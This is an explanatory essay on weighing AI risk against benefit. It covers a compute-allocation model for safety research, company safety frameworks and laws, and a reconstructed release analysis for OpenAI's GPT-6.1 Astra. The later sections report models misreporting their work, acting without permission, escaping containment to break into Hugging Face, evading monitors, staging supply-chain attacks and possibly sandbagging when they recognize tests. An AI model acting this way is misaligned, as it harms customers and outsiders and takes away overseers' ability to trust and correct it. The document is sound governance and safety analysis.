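In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers (45 percent at first), research to make models more capable (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). Its total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that the chance of losing control of AI on the way is 75 percent, which is far above what most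 AI researchers expect. He presents his results as consequences of the scenario, not as forecasts.

The monthly risk has two sources. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it exists, and building a stronger one is dangerous in itself. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly risk = (risk from the present model + risk from advancing) × exp(−S)

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, which Gan sets at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The company must therefore halve the risk almost six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay if safety research is less than 57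 percent as productive as Gan estimates.

This is the least that any policy needs, and a real company must also develop its models. Gan's solution is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for the first twelve months. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for more safety research. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as estimated. The company can shorten the first phase if the government can rule out lower productivity.

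| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | fails | 0 | 75% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5 percent to safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 percent to safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

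The second policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity it allows. Customers also receive no service during the first two years, because development doesn't end until month 30.

In Gan's main scenario, it is best to do the safety work early because a later pause leaves the company with a more dangerous model. Bostrom favors a late pause because he expects the finished system to make safety research much more productive. Gan tests a version of this idea in which productivity triples by the end of development and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final model. The best time for a twelve-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but pausing at the start instead raises the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points. Under Gan's assumptions, choosing the wrong month matters much less than not pausing at all.

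Slowing down reduces risk only if the company's safety research makes progress in the meantime. If that research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend more months with each dangerous model. In that case, forcing the company to do research with older models would raise the chance by 16.8 points.

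### Who gives up computing power

More computing power for safety has to come from customers or from research on stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from research delays both the stronger models and the point when that research ends and its computing power can serve customers.

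In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no model is delayed. If safety research takes a larger share early on, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. The best of the tested rules that also cut capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

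Whether safety work should take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on how computing power is divided after development ends. If customers would then get more than about 64 percent of it, they would lose a lot from slower capability research and do better to give up some service now. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if research takes more than 64 percent of computing power during development. Gan reports that one leading company's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research to support safety work would sacrifice less than cutting service.

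### The ceiling against the optimum

Gan reports lost services and the chance of catastrophe side by side, without converting one into the other. He gives no reason, but a conversion would need a value for losing control of AI, and the models of Jones and Bostrom give very different answers depending on whose lives count and how fast money loses its value. Leaving out the conversion lets Gan avoid that dispute and still test whether a government can keep its promises. But he can't determine which promises are worth making, so his acceptable risk is whatever ceiling the government chooses.

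If the productivity estimate is right, the second and fourth policies in the table both meet the ceiling, but customers lose much less under the fourth. The second takes away another 8.9 percent of five years' services and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 8 to 2 percent. It is the better choice if a catastrophe is at least one and a half times as bad as losing all five years of those services. Nearly everyone would consider human extinction far worse than that, so even without a precise value for extinction, we can conclude that the policy that meets the ceiling with the smallest loss of services is not the best one.

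A monthly ceiling on risk can also favor the more dangerous of two policies. Suppose one company has a 0.9 percent risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 30 months. Another has a 0.1 percent risk each month for ten months, then a 3 percent risk for one month, after which the danger is over. A ceiling of 1 percent would allow the first company's policy, which has a 24 percent total risk, and forbid the second's, which has a 4 percent total risk. A limit on total risk would avoid this mistake but still ignore what each company's AI is worth.

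The practical argument for a ceiling is that it prevents a company from justifying an enormous risk by promising an enormous benefit. In Jones's second model, someone who adopts logarithmic utility and expects infinite wealth can defend a 93 percent chance of extinction. A ceiling would rule that out, much as the minimum protection for each individual in Dutch flood law overrides the economic optimum. But Dutch engineers can estimate how often a dike will fail, while nobody has a comparable way to measure a company's monthly chance of causing an AI catastrophe. Assessors whose estimates differ tenfold could not tell whether a company was above or below 1 percent.

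Rules about computing power are easier to enforce, because inspectors can observe chips and tell the training of models from their use by customers, although they may struggle to distinguish safety research from other research. Such rules fix how long development takes but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling on risk leaves the delay uncertain. Gan compares this with Weitzman's 1974 work on whether governments should control prices or quantities. If safety research proved half as productive as estimated, keeping to the ceiling would require a delay of 25 months instead of 12, and at a quarter of the estimate it would require 52. A government that had also promised to stay ahead of a rival would have to break one of its promises, and to decide which, it would need to compare the danger of AI with the danger of falling behind.

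## How AI safety frameworks and laws weigh risk against benefit

In Gan's model, a government sets and enforces a ceiling on the risk from advanced AI. No government had done this by December 2026. The companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, under published policies called safety frameworks. Most of the laws that apply to these companies only require them to publish such a framework and follow it. Whether a model's benefits can make its risk acceptable therefore depends largely on how the companies word their own frameworks.

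AI safety frameworks and laws can set a fixed risk threshold, which benefits cannot override, or a balancing test, which allows any release whose benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose a research model is worth $2 billion to its users and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion accident, an expected loss of $100 million. A joke-writing model is worth $1 million and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the same accident, an expected loss of $5 million. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would forbid the research model and allow the joke-writing model, even though only the research model is worth more than its expected loss. A balancing test would reverse both decisions, but it would also give developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

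AI developers rarely set a limit on the probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts them with American aviation regulators, who allow a failure that would prevent safe flight at most once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It may or may not count the model's benefits in that judgment.

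### Anthropic's move to balancing

Anthropic used to promise something close to a fixed threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels." It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 8 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and if so why.

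Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company can't control the total risk. It says that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose a careful developer's customers create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and would create a 2 percent risk if they all switched to a rival's less protected model. A pause then raises the total risk if more than half of them switch, and lowers it if fewer do. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how rivals and customers would respond, which Anthropic has to guess.

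Anthropic must still meet a threshold when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay until it has one or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures. In other cases, it can base its decision on the benefits.

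The benefits considered are those "to the world." However, when Anthropic justifies a risk partly by pointing to the risks other developers already impose, it must also discuss its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those may be real benefits, but almost any successful release makes a company richer and more influential, so Anthropic could cite these benefits for nearly every model it might want to sell.

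The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities, but they don't have to know how to estimate benefits, even though the policy lets benefits justify catastrophic risks.

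On its website, Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk," but the policy doesn't require a number for either risks or benefits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into claims, for instance that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low." Readers can use these words in a calculation only if they know what numbers they stand for. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10 percent, and a probability near 10 percent would be alarming for a catastrophe.

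Outsiders have examined some of this reasoning. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the evaluation group METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency, though they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

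Weighing risk against benefit can also lead to a pause. The policy leaves Anthropic free to stop development or release even when no commitment requires it, but doesn't specify in advance when it would. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports such a pause on November 30, 2026, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

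### OpenAI and "sufficiently" small risks

OpenAI's release test does not consider benefits. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to such harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

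OpenAI's framework doesn't define how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently small. Suppose a stricter filter would halve the remaining risk from a biology model but also block a third of legitimate medical questions. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether to use it, and could hardly do so without considering the value of the lost answers. The benefits would then affect the decision, but no one would have to record how much weight they received.

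The same thing happens when OpenAI chooses who may use a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5, 2026, the company released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had already found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that it had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers. Limiting access to security professionals probably keeps much of this benefit while removing much of the danger. But each additional customer adds a little benefit and a little danger, so OpenAI can't decide where to stop by looking only at the risk.

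OpenAI may soon use a different test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. At the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It doesn't seem to have published a replacement by December.

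OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) outlines the new approach. A model must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The test is still whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and who has access to it.

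### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 resembles OpenAI's. If a model reaches a critical capability level, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. Benefits aren't part of that test, although Google DeepMind wrote of balancing risk reduction against access and innovation when it announced its first framework in 2024.

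Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that significantly helps someone carry out one of the catastrophes the framework lists, such as a biological attack, unless it could reduce the risk to a moderate level. If the risk is below that limit, Meta's leaders consider benefits as well as risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention Meta's practice of assessing both as one of the few references to cost-benefit reasoning in any developer's framework.

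xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests, and should lie less than half the time on a test that puts them under pressure to do so. These limits are easy to check. They also show that a fixed threshold isn't necessarily strict, because few people would trust an adviser who lied 49 percent of the time under pressure.

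### What rivals have released

Several companies allow themselves to consider what other developers do. Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the risks rivals already impose. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in that case, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

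Marginal risk is the added risk compared with some baseline. On the options view, it is the right thing to measure because a company can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. But each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model is 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, and each developer considers that increase negligible. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times the original level, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise this way without anyone noticing.

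Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival also helps, but two companies that take turns relaxing their safeguards could still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

### The European code and the state laws

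The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory may develop or release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The code requires each developer to set its own threshold for acceptable risk, using risk levels defined mostly in terms of capabilities, and to justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office.

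California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These numbers determine which dangers a large developer must address in its published framework, but they don't set the probability of harm at which it must hold back a model. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and must describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding on release.

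SB 53 also limits comparisons with rivals in one respect. Information that a model provides doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to check what the companies claim. This makes sense when the companies have most of the expertise, and the disclosures could help lawmakers write better rules later. But a company that promises in its framework to balance risks against benefits only has to do the balancing it described. The state can penalize it for breaking its own rules or misleading the public, but has little power to penalize it for giving too little weight to other people's lives.

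Companies can also write separate documents for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both the California law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final version closely follows SB 53. The table compares all eight texts. Their dates matter because companies often revise their frameworks.

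| Text | Do benefits count? | Whose benefits? | Who decides? | What must the developer write down or show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, in deciding whether to go ahead | The world's, and in some cases Anthropic's ability to do safety work | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | A public explanation of the balance, without required figures |
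| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not in the release test | – | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Findings on capabilities and safeguards, but no balance |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not in the release test | – | An internal governance body | A safety case, but no balance |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, in deciding on release, below a fixed limit | Society's | A leadership team | No public or quantified balance |
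| xAI, August 2025 | Not in its numerical limits | – | The company | Test results, but no balance |
| EU code, July 2025 | Not a required criterion | – | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Criteria and reasons, sent to the AI Office |
| California SB 53, 2026 | Not a required criterion | – | The developer | A public framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not a required criterion | – | The developer | Much the same as in California |

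### Unreasonable risk and the Hand formula

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024, in a bill known as SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

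"Unreasonable" may sound like a fixed limit, but in American law it usually implies balancing. The best-known statement of the test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

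B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. When a precaution reduces a danger without eliminating it, P is how much the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a developer can add a filter that cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. This prevents an expected loss of $40 million, so if the filter costs $20 million, the developer has to add it. If the developer could achieve the same reduction only by delaying the release for three months, at a cost of $300 million to itself and its customers, it would not have to delay. The delay would need to lower the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points to be worth that much. The model's benefits count as part of B because people lose them while they wait.

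The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law makes the comparison more openly, calling a risk unreasonable if it outweighs what the law regards as the usefulness of the act. A New York court could have applied the original ban in the same way, weighing risk against benefit itself instead of leaving that to the company. It would have treated 100 casualties as the threshold of harm and the model's usefulness as a reason to tolerate some chance of reaching it.

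Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version replaced the ban with duties to publish and report, like California's. People harmed by an AI model may still be able to sue for negligence, and a court could then apply the Hand formula. But this would happen only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $100 billion in assets risks causing $1 trillion in damage, the threat of lawsuits makes it take account of at most a tenth of the loss, and it does nothing to deter the developer from risking human extinction. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company weigh the risks against the benefits before release.

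### The objection to cost-benefit analysis

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis is the right tool for these decisions. Citing an international standard on risk assessment, they argue that it is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and handles effects on public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. All of these problems arise with frontier AI. If experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ a thousandfold, so will their estimates of the expected loss. An analyst may also find it easy to price the hours a chatbot saves office workers but nearly impossible to price a gradual loss of trust in elections, so the benefits will seem more certain than the harms.

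Risk thresholds arguably hide the same trade-off between risk and benefit that cost-benefit analysis makes explicit. For example, to set the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, regulators started from the record of existing aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which left one in a billion for each. The limit therefore depends on a judgment that flying was already about safe enough to be worth the risk. Regulators could have set a limit ten times stricter, but aircraft would have been more expensive.

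A probability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty either, since assessors still have to estimate the risk before they can apply the threshold, as with Gan's monthly ceiling. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because testers can observe what a model can do. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds leave out other things that affect the danger, such as how many people want to misuse the model. They also work poorly for harms that don't show up in capability tests, such as violations of people's rights.

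Britain's nuclear regulator combines thresholds with balancing. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in British law means taking any precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the safety it provides. If a new valve would prevent £1 million of expected harm, the operator may have to install it even at a cost of £2 million or £3 million. The value of the electricity can't justify a risk above the upper limit, which in that respect resembles the individual minimum in Dutch flood law.

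AI developers could adopt the same structure without precise probabilities by setting a few capability thresholds as upper limits and publishing how they weigh risks against benefits for everything below them. Meta's framework comes closest to this, though it doesn't require publication. The upper limits would still reflect a trade-off, but people could debate it once, in public, instead of a company settling it privately before each release.

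Ziosi and colleagues don't propose a replacement for cost-benefit analysis. They list how to choose a method for weighing risks against benefits as an open problem, and note that alternatives such as robust decision making are largely untested for frontier AI. Their objections apply most strongly to using the result of a cost-benefit analysis as a rule. A developer could still use the analysis as an aid, for instance to find the break-even probability of a catastrophe.

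A better argument for fixed limits is that a developer weighing the risks and benefits of its own release is likely to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, even if everyone involved is honest. The developer earns money from the release, knows a lot about its customers, and bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. An independent estimate of the benefits would help correct this, but none of the eight texts requires one.

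## The inputs for a decision on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain on the "tradeoff" between a model staying within its instructions and not giving up when it meets an obstacle.

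Some news outlets called the decision a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had also paused training of its most capable models and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

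It is hard to tell what the fifty days achieved. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, in most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without GPT-6.1's test results, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have published.

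No formal comparison of OpenAI's options seems to be public either. The options, harms and calculations below are a reconstruction of what such a comparison would need.

### The options

OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra to all its paying customers, released it only to selected ones, delayed it for more testing, or dropped it. It had recently used milder versions of the delay and the limited release with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused parts of its work on that model but still meant to release it. On September 3, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organizations and planned to include its other paying customers within days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

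A limited release can restrict what a model does as well as who may use it. OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra widely but made it refuse more requests for help with cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits this hinders some legitimate research, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work it permits.

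Neither kind of limit addresses the faults that Jain described well. Vetting customers keeps out criminals, but GPT-6.1 overstepped its instructions during ordinary tasks, and could do so for an honest customer too. Selecting customers would help mainly because fewer people would use the model, and because OpenAI could choose those with enough staff to watch it closely. The shortcomings of both limits are a reason to prefer a delay, if OpenAI could fix the faults in a reasonable time.

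The analysis also needs a baseline. Without GPT-6.1 Astra, customers would still have GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit of releasing the new model is only its improvement over the old one. Some customers might switch to a rival's model, in which case OpenAI would lose revenue but those customers would lose very little. The analysis should likewise count only the harm that the new model adds, since criminals could already try to misuse GPT-6 Astra and its rivals.

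### What a better model is worth

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that GPT-6 Astra would drive "a boom of entrepreneurship, of creativity, of economic growth, of scientific discovery," according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An analyst can't enter that statement in a cost-benefit calculation, so she would have to estimate the gain for each group of users, such as office workers, programmers, scientists and people who defend computer networks.

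The closest public evidence for office work comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, it scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Over 100 tasks, the newer model would complete about seven more and save about 58 hours. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $2,900 if an employee waits for each result, but almost nothing if the tasks run overnight. The value of the seven extra tasks depends on the cost of having a person do them.

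The best evidence of the model's value to programmers is what they pay for it. Infobae's figures put the price of GPT-6 Astra for developers at $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). A developer who buys a million tokens presumably values them at $50 or more, so revenue gives a minimum estimate of the model's total value. Revenue from GPT-6 doesn't show how much more the same developer would pay for GPT-6.1. OpenAI could find out by giving a random sample of customers early access and comparing their work with everyone else's. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the model and the usage records.

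Some benefits don't require a wide release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra discovered two unknown security flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Everyone who uses that software can become safer without access to the model. As with the virus experiments, an analyst should credit full release only with the benefits that a safer option would not provide.

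### Harms before and after release

The best-known accident with OpenAI's models happened during the company's own testing. In July, agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Israel National News reports that two of OpenAI's models had escaped containment and reached the open internet. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring.

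OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If it is right, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in customers' hands. On September 20, another model got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. GPT-6.1 was not involved in the September incident, and GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the July one.

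Declining to release a model therefore leaves some of its risk in place, and a long delay for testing can add to that risk. The table lists the main harms an analyst would have to consider.

| Harm | Who bears most of the loss | Would a limited release reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreports its work | The customer | Yes, because fewer customers rely on it |
| The model damages the customer's own files or systems | The customer | Yes, for the same reason |
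| The model breaks into another organization | Outsiders | Partly, because it can also happen in OpenAI's tests |
| Criminals use the model for attacks | Outsiders | Yes, if the vetting works |
| The model corrupts OpenAI's research on later models | Eventually, perhaps everyone | Hardly, because OpenAI uses the model itself |

OpenAI describes the last harm in its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that does research could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and these errors could weaken the safeguards on its successors.

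The losses are poorly known. *Path to Astra* doesn't say what the break-in cost Hugging Face, for example. RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption, including harm that spreads from one system to another. The losses from a single well-contained accident are therefore a poor guide to the worst cases.

### What tests of GPT-6 Astra show

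OpenAI adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. (The launch announcement gives 48 percent for Sol in what appears to be the same test.) Astra's result is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent.

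The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a different result when it tested in a simulation whether the models would carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other organizations will install. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to carry one out than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's test makes GPT-6 Astra look safer than its predecessor, while AISI's makes it look more dangerous. Both may be right, because a more capable model can complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt and fail, and a model that OpenAI trained to respect certain restrictions may still ignore others. Neither test measures the probability of an accident in real use, but an analyst who saw only OpenAI's results would probably underestimate it.

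Analysts also have to multiply the rate of incidents per task by the number of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If people give the better model twice as many tasks, the number of serious incidents stays about the same.

Repeated attempts also help criminals. In OpenAI's tests of ways to get around the model's cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the success rate of a single attempt to about a fifth of what it was, from 41 to 8.5 percent. But if someone could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall only from 99.5 to 59 percent. OpenAI has other defenses, including filters outside the model and stricter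 treatment of suspicious accounts. How well these work against a persistent attacker matters more than the refusal rate.

Tests become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi suspects that it was in effect holding back on some biology tests, whether or not it chose to. That is speculation, but a safety case that relies on good behavior in tests needs evidence that the model wasn't holding back.

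### The break-even probability

In October 2025, RAND published a report on the conditions under which the benefits of different ways to prevent, limit or respond to AI risks would justify their costs. Break-even analysis identifies those conditions for a single decision. The figures in the example below are invented because no public source gives real ones.

Suppose full release of a model brings $2 billion more in benefits than limited release, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. (At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.) Let p be the amount by which full release raises the probability of the catastrophe. Full release is the better option if

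p × $1 trillion < $2 billion

or p below 0.2 percent.

Now suppose that p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 percent, depending on whether the model has a hidden fault. The average is 0.3 percent, so full release adds $2 billion in benefits but $3 billion in expected losses, and limited release is better by $1 billion. If OpenAI could find out before choosing whether the fault exists, it would keep a faulty model limited and release a sound one fully, gaining $2 billion over limited release. The model has a 50 percent chance of being sound, so the information is worth $1 billion.

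Changing the loss tenfold in either direction gives these results.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Break-even added probability | Better option without more information | Advantage ($ billion) | Value of knowing p ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2% | Full release | 1.7 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | Limited release | 1 | 1 |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | Limited release | 28 | 1 |

In the top row, full release is worthwhile even if the model has the fault, so the information can't change the decision. In the bottom row, limited release is much better, but the information is worth no more than in the middle row because its only benefit is letting OpenAI collect the $2 billion safely.

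Real tests are less reliable than this. Suppose a sound model always passes, but a faulty one also passes with probability q, perhaps because it behaves better when it recognizes a test. With a loss of $1 trillion, the value of the test in billions of dollars is

1 − 2q

A test that misses a fifth of faulty models is worth $600 million, but one that misses half is worth nothing, because even after a pass the expected loss from full release equals the benefit. With a loss of $10 trillion, the value is 1 − 29q, and the test is useless if it misses more than about 3 percent of faulty models. As models get better at recognizing tests, a whole testing program can therefore become worthless for the most serious harms while remaining useful for smaller ones.

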